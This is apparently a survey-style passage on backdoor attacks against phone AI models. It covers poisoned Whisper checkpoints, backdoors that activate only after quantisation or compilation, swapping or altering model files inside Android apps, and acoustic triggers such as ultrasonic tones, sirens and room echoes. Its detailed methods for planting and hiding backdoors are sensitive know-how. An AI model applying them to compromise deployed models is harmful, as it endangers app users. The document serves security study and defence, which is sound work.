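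An app that ships a downloaded checkpoint unchanged gets no such protection, and shipping unchanged models is common, at least for images. Most of the models in Huang and colleagues' 2021 survey of Android apps were identical files from one Google library. Speech developers also have a reason to ship models unchanged, because a general-purpose recogniser is useful without further training. Converting the checkpoint to run on a phone doesn't fine-tune it, since ordinary conversion rounds the weights without retraining them.

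The result for Whisper-medium is based on only two targets and a fixed phrase, and the attacker did not try to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Krčo and colleagues cite work on language models in which fine-tuning itself activates a backdoor, so fine-tuning might not stop a more determined attacker so easily.

They also tested voice anonymisation, which changes a recording so that listeners can't match it to the speaker. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. On Whisper-medium, it reduced the attack's success rate to 7.3% for Dev Patel and 3.4% for Naomi Watts. Another method, which transcribes the speech and generates a new recording in a different voice, reduced the rate to close to zero.

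An attacker who expects anonymisation can include anonymised clips of the victim in the second training phase. This raised the attack's success rate on anonymised speech to between 52.6% and 99.1%, depending on the model, the target and the method. Anonymisation would also be an awkward defence on a phone, because the method that generates a new recording needs its own speech recogniser. A developer who has a second recogniser they trust could use its transcript instead.

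### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Developers often quantise speech models before putting them in an app. *Quantization for OpenAI's Whisper Models* (2025) concludes that quantisation makes Whisper smaller without making it less accurate or slower. An ordinary backdoor carries over into the quantised file. Another kind works only after quantisation and stays dormant at full precision, where a developer is most likely to test the model.

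The trick relies on rounding. A simple quantiser chooses a step size s and replaces each weight w with

s × round(w / s)

With a step size of 0.01, every weight between 0.105 and 0.115 rounds to 0.11. The attacker can move a weight anywhere within that range, which changes the full-precision model but not the quantised one.

For example, one unit inside a speech model could add up ten weighted inputs and activate the backdoor when the total exceeds 1.08. The trigger sets all ten inputs to 1, while ordinary speech sets only three or four.

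| Version of the model | Each weight | Total with the trigger | Does the backdoor activate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first version | 0.112 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Published checkpoint | 0.106 | 1.06 | No |
| Developer's quantised copy | 0.11 | 1.10 | Yes |

The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored model and works out the range within which each weight rounds to the same value when quantised. The attacker then retrains the model to ignore the trigger, while keeping every weight in its range. A real model has so many weights that each needs to move only a little. When the developer quantises the checkpoint, the rounding undoes the retraining and restores the backdoor.

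Ma, Qiu and colleagues showed in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) that this works with unmodified quantisation from two standard tools for phone models, TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) and PyTorch Mobile. In one PyTorch Mobile test, the full-precision model gave the attacker's output on 0.7% of images with the trigger. After quantisation for ARM processors, the type found in phones, that rose to 99.52%. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 92.58% before quantisation and 92.63% after, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

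All the models in that study classified images. Ma and colleagues expected audio models to be vulnerable too, but left them to future work. They also didn't test on a phone. Running TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit models on their PC took about six seconds per image, so they simulated the integer arithmetic instead. The simulation matters little for the main finding, because the rounding happens when the developer converts the model, before it reaches a phone.

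A developer has the best chance of noticing the backdoor in the converted file, but that file is also the hardest to examine. Many detection methods need gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes inside the model, and a .tflite file doesn't readily provide them. Ma and colleagues ran four detectors on the full-precision models, and none identified the backdoor. Google's TensorFlow Lite team told them that changing its software couldn't fix the problem, because it comes from quantisation in general.

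A simple precaution is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising. In the example above, lowering five of the ten weights from 0.106 to 0.104 makes them round to 0.10 instead of 0.11. The total drops to 1.05, and the backdoor no longer activates. Small amounts of noise had this effect on the two image models that Ma and colleagues tried, with little loss of accuracy. But somewhat larger amounts brought the backdoor back, because the noise began to undo the retraining that had hidden it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so can't tell whether the amount of noise is right.

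### How much the attacker must know about the quantiser

The attacker has to predict how developers will quantise the model, which is easier when developers use the default settings of a public tool. Ma and colleagues prepared models for one TensorFlow Lite setting and found that the backdoor also worked under two others, with success rates above 99%. However, all three settings round the weights in the same way.

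Quantising a model to 8 bits instead of 4 can weaken a backdoor that quantisation activates, but it isn't reliable protection. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a backdoor in image models succeeded 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% after quantisation to 4 bits. According to Ma and colleagues, the same attack reached only about 31% in one case at 8 bits, where the rounding ranges are narrower. But *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack on image models and obtained more than 90% at 8 bits.

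The closest evidence to speech transcription comes from translation models. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that translate English text into Ukrainian. Like Whisper, these models have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output one piece at a time. After quantisation, they swapped the words for friend and enemy in up to 85.02% of cases, although the researchers had measured no such errors at full precision. Quantisation itself triggered the errors, so no special word or sound was needed.

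A transcription model with the same flaw could, in principle, pass every test on the developer's computer and then transcribe certain words incorrectly for every user. The translation experiment used artificial military messages, which may have made the swap easier to learn, and its success varied with the quantiser and the model. Dardini and colleagues got their best results for an insider, who knows which quantiser the developer will use, rather than an outsider, who has to guess.

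The quantisation tool may also be malicious. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents QURA, an attack that plants a backdoor by manipulating how the tool rounds weights. The attacker doesn't need to change the original model, so inspecting that checkpoint, however thoroughly, wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The tool needs some of the developer's data, but developers often supply this anyway to help preserve accuracy.

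A developer could quantise the same checkpoint with a second, trusted tool and compare the files. But some legitimate tools also adjust their rounding to preserve accuracy, so a difference would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove tampering.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

Before a model runs on a device, a compiler may rewrite its calculations to make them faster. The new version should be mathematically equivalent, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. On a computer that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 100.8, and that rounds to 101.

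In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences of no more than about one millionth between the original and compiled versions of ordinary image models, too small to change any prediction in their sample. They then built models that amplify such differences. A trigger pushes a value inside the model so close to a threshold that it stays below the threshold in the original model but crosses it in the compiled one. The rest of the model then produces the attacker's output when the threshold is crossed.

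The study tested six image models with three unmodified compilers, including ONNX Runtime. The trigger did no better than chance before compilation but succeeded in 96.6% to 100% of cases afterwards. On clean images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also succeeded about 99% of the time on text classifiers. The main experiments ran on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia graphics card, and the study did not include speech models or phones.

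Fine-tuning weakens this attack, as it does the backdoor in Whisper-medium. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models before compiling them, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8%. Chance would give about 10% for the first two models and 1% for the third, so fine-tuning removed most but not all of the effect.

They also searched 100 popular published models for inputs whose label changes after compilation, and found such inputs for 31 of the models. These inputs are closer to adversarial examples than to backdoors, because nobody had planted a hidden rule. The researchers had to search for images on which a model was almost undecided between two labels.

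It is hard to predict how well a compiler backdoor would work on phones because their many different processors may calculate the same model in slightly different ways. A backdoor built for one compiler sometimes failed with another, which would limit how many users it could affect. But Chen and colleagues also made a backdoor that succeeded 99.79% of the time with one combination of compiler and hardware and no more often than chance with five others. If an attacker could do the same with phone processors, the backdoor might be inactive on every phone the developer tests but active on a phone model that some customers own.

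## Can a model already inside an app be replaced by a backdoored one?

An attacker with no influence over the developer's data, checkpoint or tools can still copy the model out of the finished app, alter it and put it back. Researchers have done this with image models from dozens of Android apps. None of their studies tested a speech model this way, although parts of the method should carry over. The attacker must also get the altered model onto somebody else's phone, which most of the studies assume is possible.

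A model file from an app is harder to backdoor than a downloaded checkpoint because its format is meant for running the model, not training it, and the attacker doesn't have the developer's training data. One way around this is to leave the original model unchanged and attach something to it.

### Attaching a trigger detector

Yuanchun Li and colleagues took this approach in *DeepPayload* (2021). They added a trigger detector, a small separate network that reads the same input as the original model and estimates whether the trigger is present. They also added a selector, a few arithmetic operations that choose between the original output and the attacker's:

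y = m · target + (1 − m) · original

Here m is 1 if the detector's score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a recogniser knows three commands, someone says "stop", and the attacker wants "call". This example is hypothetical because the DeepPayload tests used image models.

| | "stop" | "play" | "call" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's target | 0 | 0 | 1 |
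| Output without the trigger (m = 0) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Output with the trigger (m = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold keeps the backdoor from changing the model's output on ordinary speech. If the selector used the detector's raw score instead, a score of 0.3 on ordinary speech would lower the score for "stop" from 0.90 to 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 and raise the score for "call" to 0.32.

How often the attack works depends almost entirely on how often the detector catches the trigger. The researchers' main reported success rate, 93.5%, is the detector's accuracy, which also counts images without the trigger that it correctly ignored. The detector caught 89.3% of the triggers, which is closer to an attack success rate. Both figures are for one trigger, an alert icon. For the two other triggers, the detector caught only 58.1% and 73.2%.

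The team then collected 43,507 apps, found 116 with suitable models and tried to alter them all.

| Outcome | Apps |
|---|---|
| The altered app ran without crashing | 54 |
| Anti-repackaging protection stopped the altered app | 34 |
| The tool could not decode the model | 18 |
| The model took unsupported inputs, in some cases voice | 8 |
| The model used an unsupported data type | 2 |

The study counted an attack as successful if the altered app still ran. The 54 successes therefore show that those apps accepted a changed model, but not that a trigger made each of them do something harmful. Speech appears in the study only among the eight apps with unsupported inputs, which the tool could not attack.

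### Rebuilding a model so that it can learn again

Anyone who opens a DeepPayload model in a program that draws its layers can see the extra branch. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* presents BARWM, an attack that keeps the original structure. The researchers read the layers and weights from an app's model file and rebuilt the model in Keras, a framework that supports training. They checked that the copy gave the same outputs as the original, then trained a backdoor into the copy and converted it back to the phone format. They collected images that matched the model's labels to use in place of the developer's training data.

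The researchers gathered 38,387 apps from Google Play and a Chinese app store and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. Forty models classified images, 31 detected objects, five recognised body poses and two restyled pictures. They couldn't identify the task of the other 11. None of the identified tasks was speech, as expected, because the team had picked app categories related to images. Only 11 of the 89 models had functions and labels clear enough for the attack.

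The table compares BARWM with DeepPayload and with a much cruder attack that retrains the model to respond to a white square in the corner of the image. The MobileNetV2 columns show results for a standard model for phones, tested on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, 11 app models | Attack success rate, 11 app models | Clean accuracy, MobileNetV2 | Attack success rate, MobileNetV2 |
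|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.22% | – | 68.07% | – |
| DeepPayload | 87.90% | 83.88% | 62.33% | 68.41% |
| White square | 90.83% | 95.34% | 57.65% | 88.89% |
| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% | 61.27% | 93.25% |

MobileNetV2 lost 6.8 percentage points of clean accuracy under BARWM, which a developer would notice in a routine test. The app models seem to have lost almost no accuracy on average, but that average probably understates the loss in real use. Retraining also fitted the models to the images the researchers had collected, and five of the 11 BARWM models became more accurate than the originals. The app's real users might supply rather different images. The accuracy of a model that recognises pneumonia fell from 90.06% to 85.26%.

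BARWM's triggers are faint pixel changes that a separate network computes for each image. On the app models, these triggers succeeded only about one percentage point more often than the white square, so the attack's success depends mostly on rebuilding and retraining the model. An attacker could backdoor a speech model by rebuilding and retraining it in the same way, but with a simpler trigger.

BARWM's comparison with DeepPayload is not entirely fair, because it used a handwritten "T" as DeepPayload's trigger and a detector that was only 83.46% accurate. BARWM also reports that DeepPayload cut the clean accuracy of ResNet50, a larger image model, from 68.08% to 31.36%, while the DeepPayload paper reports losses of no more than 1.4 percentage points. BARWM suggests that deeper models are more sensitive to the added branch. But the selector leaves the original scores unchanged when the detector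 finds no trigger (m = 0), so the detector must have reacted to about half of the clean images. This is possibly because the standard version of ResNet50 expects pixel values on a different scale from MobileNetV2, and a detector trained on one scale will misread the other.

All of the BARWM experiments ran on a server, and the researchers report no results for backdoored models running inside the original apps.

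The *SoK* survey by Huang and colleagues describes a third method, an attack called TYPHON. It rebuilds a writable copy of the model and calculates new values for selected weights, without any training. It can plant a backdoor or just make the model worse. The difficulty is finding the few weights that matter and changing them without spoiling the model's other answers.

### Hiding a program in the weights

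A replaced model can also carry ordinary malware. In *MalModel*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid malicious programs inside image models. A standard weight has four bytes, and the last two hardly affect its value. In one example, any change to those two bytes leaves the weight between 0.03564 and 0.03589. An attacker can therefore fill them with pieces of a program.

MalModel adds a trigger detector based on DeepPayload's, but this one doesn't change the model's answers. When it detects the trigger, altered code elsewhere in the app reassembles the hidden program and runs it. The attack therefore requires changing the app's code as well as the model. The program runs with the app's permissions, which in a speech app would normally include the microphone.

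The attack worked on 24 of 58 apps, or 41%. In one, a traffic sign recogniser, a blurred picture released a program that copied the phone's text message records. None of the roughly 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged any of the altered apps, though 22 to 38 of them had flagged each of the same malware samples in its original form.

Hua and colleagues report an added delay of at most 39 milliseconds each time the app uses the model. The delay is longer when the model loads, because the app extracts the hidden program then. With a 2.09-megabyte program inside, MobileNetV2 took 1.3 seconds to load instead of 0.15. Someone opening a voice app might notice the delay but would probably attribute it to the phone.

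The 41% figure does not independently support DeepPayload's results. The two studies share two authors, Jiayi Hua and Haoyu Wang, and both report collecting 43,507 apps, so they may well have used the same collection. MalModel's 34 failures include three apps whose models process text or speech. Hua and colleagues think suitable triggers and detectors would extend the attack to these apps, but didn't test this.

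Small speech models would also have little room for a hidden program. The keyword spotter that Koffas and colleagues ran on a phone has 284,778 weights. Replacing three bytes of each weight would make room for about 850 kilobytes, enough for only the smallest of the seven malware samples. If the developer had quantised the model to 8 bits, each weight would be a single byte, leaving no spare bytes to replace. A transcription model with hundreds of millions of full-precision weights would have ample room.

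### Changing the code around the model

An attacker can also corrupt a model's results without changing the model. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the code that prepares images in Android apps. Of 517 apps with TensorFlow Lite models, 320 used Google's ML Kit, and the researchers inserted their code into 261 of those (81.56%).

That percentage measures successful insertions. In the researchers' two example apps, face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working after the code rotated the image. Because the attack has no trigger, users would soon notice a fault. In a speech app, similar code could scale the acoustic features wrongly and make the recogniser unreliable for everyone.

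Someone who can change an app's code could do more harm without a backdoored model, for example by making the app place a call when it hears "stop" or send recordings to a server. A backdoored model is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to avoid code scanners, or who can overwrite the model file but not the code.

### Would these attacks work on speech?

Keyword spotting is the closest match to image classification, because the model also returns a fixed list of scores. DeepPayload's selector would work on those scores without modification. Rebuilding and retraining the model should work too, since the network is small and public recordings of spoken commands are easy to find. The training step is well tested. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* used everyday sounds as triggers and reached an attack success rate close to 100% with 5% of the training samples poisoned.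 Those models did not come from apps, so the full sequence from extracting a model to producing a working altered app remains untested.

If the app computes the acoustic features outside the model, the attacker must compute the same features, on the same scale, to train a detector or retrain the model. A mistake could make the detector react to clean audio, as it apparently did to about half of the clean images with ResNet50. An attacker can avoid guessing how the features are computed by recording what the running app passes to its model, as Huang and colleagues did for *THEMIS*.

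BARWM computes a different trigger for each image, so the attacker needs to have the image first. An attacker can't do this for live speech because they don't know in advance what the person will say. They would need to use a fixed sound or a property of the voice as the trigger instead.

**Continuous listening.** A photo app runs its model when someone takes a picture, but a keyword spotter may run every second for hours, so false activations add up quickly. If half of DeepPayload's test images contained the alert icon, its 93.5% accuracy and 89.3% detection rate would imply false activations on 2.3% of the images without the icon. At that rate, a model that checked one clip per second would issue about 83 false commands an hour. The attacker could reduce these by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more real triggers.

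A trigger may also fall across the boundary between two clips, so each contains only part of it. Many apps average the scores of several clips before acting, so one altered clip might have no effect. Some streaming models also carry information from one clip to the next through extra inputs and outputs. Multiple inputs or outputs were the most common reason for failure in the MalModel study, accounting for 18 of the 34 apps. Hua and colleagues say they could attack such models after working out by hand what each input and output meant.

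A recogniser like Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, so a selector would have to act at every step and keep track of its position in the attacker's phrase. It could insert a fixed sentence this way, but it couldn't easily add a "not" in the right place, because the right place depends on what the person said.

Retraining is the more natural method for transcription, and the attacker may not need to rebuild the app's model. If the app uses a public checkpoint, they can download the original, plant a backdoor as Krčo and colleagues did, and convert the result to the app's format. The new file would still have to match the app's inputs, outputs and vocabulary. Krčo and colleagues' results suggest that the attack would work much better with Whisper-medium than with the smaller versions that phones tend to run.

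Many speaker verification models output a list of numbers, which the app compares with the owner's stored profile. A selector needs a fixed target, but the right target differs from phone to phone. An attacker could estimate the target for one chosen person by running their copy of the model on a recording of that person, but a single altered app could not open every user's account this way.

### Getting the altered model onto the victim's phone

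An attacker can do everything described so far on their own computer. Huang and colleagues consider model-altering attacks comparatively practical for this reason, but they mean attacks on an installation the attacker controls. To harm someone else, the attacker has to replace the genuine model on that person's phone with the altered one.

The usual assumption is that the attacker repackages the app. Sang and colleagues expect the attacker to publish the altered copy in a third-party store, and they say that most such stores seldom check an app's authenticity. The victim still has to find and install the copy. Android won't install the copy as an update to the genuine app because its signature is different, so people who already have the genuine app are fairly safe unless they remove that app first. Huang and colleagues call repackaging impracticable and detectable as a way to attack apps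 that users have already installed.

Repackaging also failed against the 34 of 116 apps (29%) in the *DeepPayload* study that had protection against it. All of these app studies used Android, so they provide little evidence about iPhones, where outsiders have fewer ways to distribute an altered app.

If an app downloads its model after installation, an attacker could also intercept the download and substitute their own file, as Li and colleagues point out. This works only if the app doesn't check the file and the connection is either unprotected or has protection the attacker can defeat. An attacker who broke into the server that supplies the model would be more dangerous, since every phone that downloaded the new version would receive the backdoor. Attacks on model downloads deserve more attention for speech than the image studies suggest, because large transcription models are often downloaded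 separately from the app.

DeepPayload also discusses replacing models through shared storage. If an app keeps its model in a shared folder, another app with permission to write there can overwrite the file. The victim's copy of the app remains genuine, so checking its signature won't detect the replacement. Newer versions of Android restrict access to shared folders, and developers can avoid the problem by keeping models in the app's private storage.

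An attacker with full control of the phone can replace a model even in an app's private storage. But they can also listen through the microphone, read messages and control other apps, so a false transcript would add little. Replacing the model might be worthwhile if they expected to lose access and wanted to keep some influence, at least until the next update overwrote it.

An attacker doesn't need to get an altered model onto someone else's phone if the attack works from their own. Suppose a bank's app verifies the speaker on the phone and the bank's server trusts the result. A thief who has somebody's password could install an altered app on their own phone that accepts any voice. They wouldn't need a trigger, or even a backdoored model, because they could just change the code that reports the result. The bank could prevent this by verifying the voice on its own server.

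### Documented cases

One entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers a research exercise but could be mistaken for a real incident. The case involved no real victims and no attack on a speech model. PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps*, which reproduces the case, labels it an exercise and names the five DeepPayload researchers. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, also has an entry for it, which describes the 54 apps as vulnerable and mentions uses such as cash recognition, parental control, face authentication and financial services. These are the apps that kept running after the researchers altered them.

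The *SoK* survey of July 2026 lists four backdoor attacks on phone models: DeepPayload, MalModel, BARWM and the quantisation attack by Ma and colleagues. All four teams tested their attacks on images. None of these sources documents anyone replacing the speech model in a published app with a backdoored one. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a victim would probably mistake one wrong command or one odd sentence in a transcript for an ordinary recognition error.

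## Which sounds trigger a backdoor through a phone's microphone?

An attacker can't exploit a backdoored model unless the phone's microphone picks up the trigger. In the most direct test of this, Koffas and colleagues used a tone too high for people to hear. They trained their ten-word recogniser on data that included 80 poisoned clips, each with a one-second tone at 21 kHz and the label "off". They installed the model in their test app on a Huawei P9 Lite, an Android phone, and played the tone through a Lenovo laptop or a set of Philips home cinema speakers. They placed the phone next to the loudspeaker or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away, and ran each test 15 times.

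With the home cinema speakers, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at distances up to one metre. If each run was a single attempt, that means at least 13 of 15 attempts succeeded. With the laptop, the success rate was high only when the phone was right next to it, because the laptop's tone faded much faster with distance.

The tone worked in silence, but when the researchers said the other nine words while it played, their speech overpowered it. The attack did better when they spoke softly or the phone was further from their mouths. An attacker could therefore issue a command in a quiet room, perhaps to turn off an alarm while its owner is asleep, but couldn't reliably change a command that someone was speaking.

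The model always output one of ten words, even when nobody spoke, so in the silent tests the app could have shown "off" without the tone. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, but the poor results further from the laptop suggest it was rare.

The researchers used their own app, so their test shows that a backdoored speech model can respond to a sound on a real phone, but not that any app in a store contains one.

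### Why most speech apps would miss this tone

Koffas and colleagues sampled audio 44,100 times a second, which captures frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, just above their trigger tone. At the usual 16,000 samples a second, the limit is 8,000 hertz. Audio software normally filters out frequencies above the new limit before it reduces the sampling rate, which removes the tone.

Without that filter, the tone would appear at a false frequency of 21,000 − 16,000 = 5,000 hertz. The model would then receive an audible-range tone instead of the trigger it learned.

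The sampling rate also limits who could carry out the attack. The original training clips were sampled at 16 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues had to convert them all to 44.1 kHz before adding the tone. They acknowledge that an attacker facing such a dataset would have to change all of it, which someone who only uploads a few clips can't do. The conversion probably also made the tone easier to learn. It left the clean clips empty above 8 kHz, so the tone was the only sound the model encountered in that range.

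*Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* tested a 21 kHz trigger on spoken words sampled at 16 kHz. The attack success rate was 14.58% on one network and 2.45% on another, about what chance might produce with ten possible words. Triggers made from random noise or everyday sounds all had success rates above 96% on the same networks.

A more recent study of how to detect triggers, *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It reports 100% success for an "ultrasonic" trigger on audiobook recordings sampled at 16 kHz. A 16 kHz file can't hold an ultrasonic tone, so either the researchers raised the sampling rate or the model received something else, such as a tone folded down into the audible range. They did not include this trigger in their playback tests.

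A developer can therefore rule out the 21 kHz tone as a trigger if the app gives its model properly filtered audio sampled at 16 kHz. The filtering does not remove triggers below 8 kHz, which include all the others in this section.

### What a success rate can and can't show

Most published success rates come from digital mixing, in which researchers add the trigger to a sound file and feed the file to the model. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, for example, mixes clicks into both the training and the test recordings, at between half and twice the power of the speech. A high success rate in such a test shows that the model has learned to respond to the trigger, but not that a microphone would pick up the trigger well enough to activate the backdoor.

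Playing the trigger over the air is a harder test because echoes, background noise and cheap equipment can distort it. A loudspeaker plays the trigger, a microphone records it, and the researchers feed the recording to a model that usually runs on a computer.

When the speech and the trigger come from the same loudspeaker, the trigger stays equally loud relative to the speech at any distance. In a real attack, the user may hold the phone close to their mouth while the trigger comes from across the room. Speech drowned out the tone in the phone test for this reason.

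An app adds its own processing when it runs the model, such as choosing a sampling rate and requiring a minimum score before it acts. Any of these steps could weaken a trigger that worked on a computer.

### Everyday sounds

A trigger can be audible as long as nobody finds it suspicious. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* used rain, whistles and birdsong as triggers, and the attacks succeeded between 96.13% and 99.97% of the time on spoken words. Those triggers lasted for the whole one-second clip, but a tenth of a second of rain still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Rain at a tenth of its original amplitude succeeded more than 85% of the time.

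These tests were all digital. The researchers also recorded people speaking while cicadas sang and report that the success rate remained high, but they don't say what device they used or how far away the insects were. We therefore can't tell from this test how quickly such a trigger weakens with distance.

An attacker who plays a sound at a person speaking live has trouble timing it, because they don't know when the person will start talking. Lan and colleagues tested a half-second whistle and poisoned only clips of the target word, leaving the labels correct. The attack succeeded 36.17% of the time when the whistle was always in the same place in the training clips, and 56.65% when its position varied. Both rates are far below those for whistles in the earlier study, which changed the labels and used a whistle as long as the clip.

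Everyday sounds can also trigger a backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to be present or play anything. But if the trigger were rain, the app would misrecognize every command whenever it rained, and users would soon complain. A rarer sound, such as thunder, is less likely to expose the backdoor but may not occur for months.

In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) trained a speech encoder to respond to a beep followed by a bark, so that it would not be activated by accident. This sequence raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 81.9%, while the reverse order raised it only to 12.5%. A tester who tried sounds one at a time would miss a backdoor like this. In this experiment, the sounds were mixed into the speech digitally rather than played into a microphone.

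The same researchers ran one of the most careful playback tests on their main trigger, a siren. An iPad played 204 speech clips, and a MacBook one metre away recorded them. In some trials the siren came from the same loudspeaker as the speech, and in others from a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone. The table gives the word error rates.

| Input | Clean model | Backdoored model |
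|---|---|---|
| Speech, digital file | 11.22% | 11.46% |
| Speech, played aloud | 15.30% | 16.56% |
| Speech and siren, digital file | 13.77% | 99.88% |
| Speech and siren, one loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% |
| Speech and siren, two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% |

The backdoor caused most of the damage but not all of it, because playing the siren aloud also raised the clean model's error rate by about ten percentage points. Moving the siren to a separate loudspeaker didn't weaken the effect. The siren was about as loud as the speech, and together they reached around 80 decibels, so anyone nearby would have heard it clearly.

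This attack makes the encoder produce nearly the same internal representation whatever the person says. The transcript becomes useless, but the attacker can't choose its words. On a phone, the siren could block a voice command or ruin a dictated note, but it couldn't insert a request for a bank transfer.

### Noise computed to suit the model

An attacker can compute a trigger sound instead of picking an existing one. A program starts with random noise and adjusts it step by step until a model responds strongly. Shi and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to make short triggers that work at any point in a recording. According to Lan and colleagues, the attacker in that work had to control the model's training and be able to change the entire dataset.

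*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) later tested a 200-millisecond trigger of this kind over the air. The trigger succeeded much less often than it did digitally, between 35% and 98% of the time depending on the speech model. A success rate from only one model can therefore be misleading.

Lan and colleagues included recorded background noise when they computed the trigger for their attack, FlowMur. In digital tests on English commands, its success rate was 99.83%. In the playback test, an iPhone 13 played the audio and a MacBook one metre away recorded it.

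| Place | Background noise | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | About 38 decibels | 94.81% | 82.67% |
| Restaurant | About 50 decibels | 72.69% | 63.56% |

The attack was less successful at two and four metres, especially in the restaurant. But the recogniser also did worse at its ordinary task there, and background noise offers little protection if it also makes the app barely usable.

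In those trials, the iPhone played clips that already contained both the speech and the trigger. The researchers then asked six people to speak commands in the lab while the iPhone played only the trigger from a metre away. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for every participant. FlowMur can therefore override live speech, which the 21 kHz tone couldn't do.

However, someone speaking to a phone would probably hear the trigger, even though it may be hard to notice in a training clip. Most listeners judged FlowMur's poisoned clips to be clean when the trigger was 30 decibels quieter than the speech, or a thousandth of its power. In the playback tests, the default volume for both triggers and speech was 55 decibels, close to normal conversation.

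In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a trigger that people can't hear but that a 16 kHz recording can still capture. They treated the spectrogram as an image, measured which faint patterns in it changed a model's answers most, and built the trigger from those patterns. They trained with simulated echoes and varied timing.

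The resulting sound stays within 0 to 8 kHz, and ordinary loudspeakers can play it. It was at least 3.54 decibels below the background noise, or less than 45% of the noise's power. The researchers report success rates above 98.2% in digital tests and above 81.0% over the air, for both spoken commands and speaker recognition. It is a more worrying inaudible trigger than the 21 kHz tone because an app can't remove it just by recording at the usual rate.

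### Changes to a voice

A trigger can also be a change to the speech itself, which *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) distinguishes from an added sound. Its trigger is timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. Other researchers have raised the pitch of a clip, changed its rhythm or emotion, or applied an electric guitar effect. *GDBack* uses a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others without changing their strength.

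In digital tests on a speaker recognition model, Wang and colleagues reproduced several of these triggers and measured success rates of 95.8% for a pitch trigger, 97% for a musical style and 100% for a change of emotion. But they poisoned 20% of the training data, compared with 0.59% in the phone test, and they did not include any of these three triggers in their playback tests.

Lan and colleagues regard such attacks as impractical because the attacker must have the recording first, which rules out live speech from a victim. That requirement matters much less when the attacker supplies the speech. For example, someone trying to get past a speaker verification check could record their own voice, alter it on a computer and play the result to the phone.

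Playback might still spoil the trigger. A small loudspeaker alters timbre, and a room's echoes change the delays between frequencies, so a digital test is weak evidence of how well a trigger like *GDBack*'s would survive playback. A pitch change should survive better, because neither a loudspeaker nor a room normally shifts the pitch of a voice.

The backdoors by Krčo and colleagues use the victim's natural voice as the trigger, so no one has to alter live speech. However, the researchers tested them only on digital files.

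*MasterKey* (2023) demonstrated a backdoor attack on speaker verification in which the attacker supplies the trigger sound. The attack worked both over the air and over a telephone line. An ordinary line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, a much narrower range than a phone app would normally record, so the trigger must work within that range. The success rate was 100% with 15% of the training data poisoned, but only about 50% with 3%.

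### The echo of a room

Every room adds its own pattern of echoes to a voice. TrojanRoom, an attack by Chen and colleagues, trains a model to respond to the pattern of one chosen room. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor just by speaking in that room, without a loudspeaker.

The room's pattern is called its impulse response, which is roughly what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. If x is the speech and h the impulse response, the microphone receives

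T(x) = h ∗ x

where ∗ means adding up delayed and weakened copies of the speech. Suppose the only echo arrives two samples late at half strength. A sound with the values 2, 1 then becomes 2, 1, 1, 0.5.

The attacker doesn't have to measure the echoes in advance. They can estimate the room's size, its materials and where the microphone is, and a neural network generates plausible echoes for the training data. One of its inputs is the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels:

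reverberation time = 24 · ln(10) · V / (−c · S · ln(1 − α))

Here V is the room's volume, S its surface area, c the speed of sound and α the average share of sound its surfaces absorb. One of the test rooms measured 6.80 by 5.85 by 2.70 metres, giving a volume of 107 cubic metres and a surface area of 148 square metres. If the surfaces absorbed 20% of the sound, the reverberation time would be 0.52 seconds. With enough carpet and curtains to absorb 35%, it would be 0.27 seconds, so refurnishing a room can change the trigger a great deal.

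Chen and colleagues tested six speech models in five rooms. When speech was played through a loudspeaker, the average success rates ranged from 92.85% to 98.52% for spoken commands and from 97.41% to 100% for speaker recognition. When five volunteers spoke live from 1.5 metres away, the averages ranged from 43.39% to 95.05% for commands and from 85.71% to 100% for speaker recognition.

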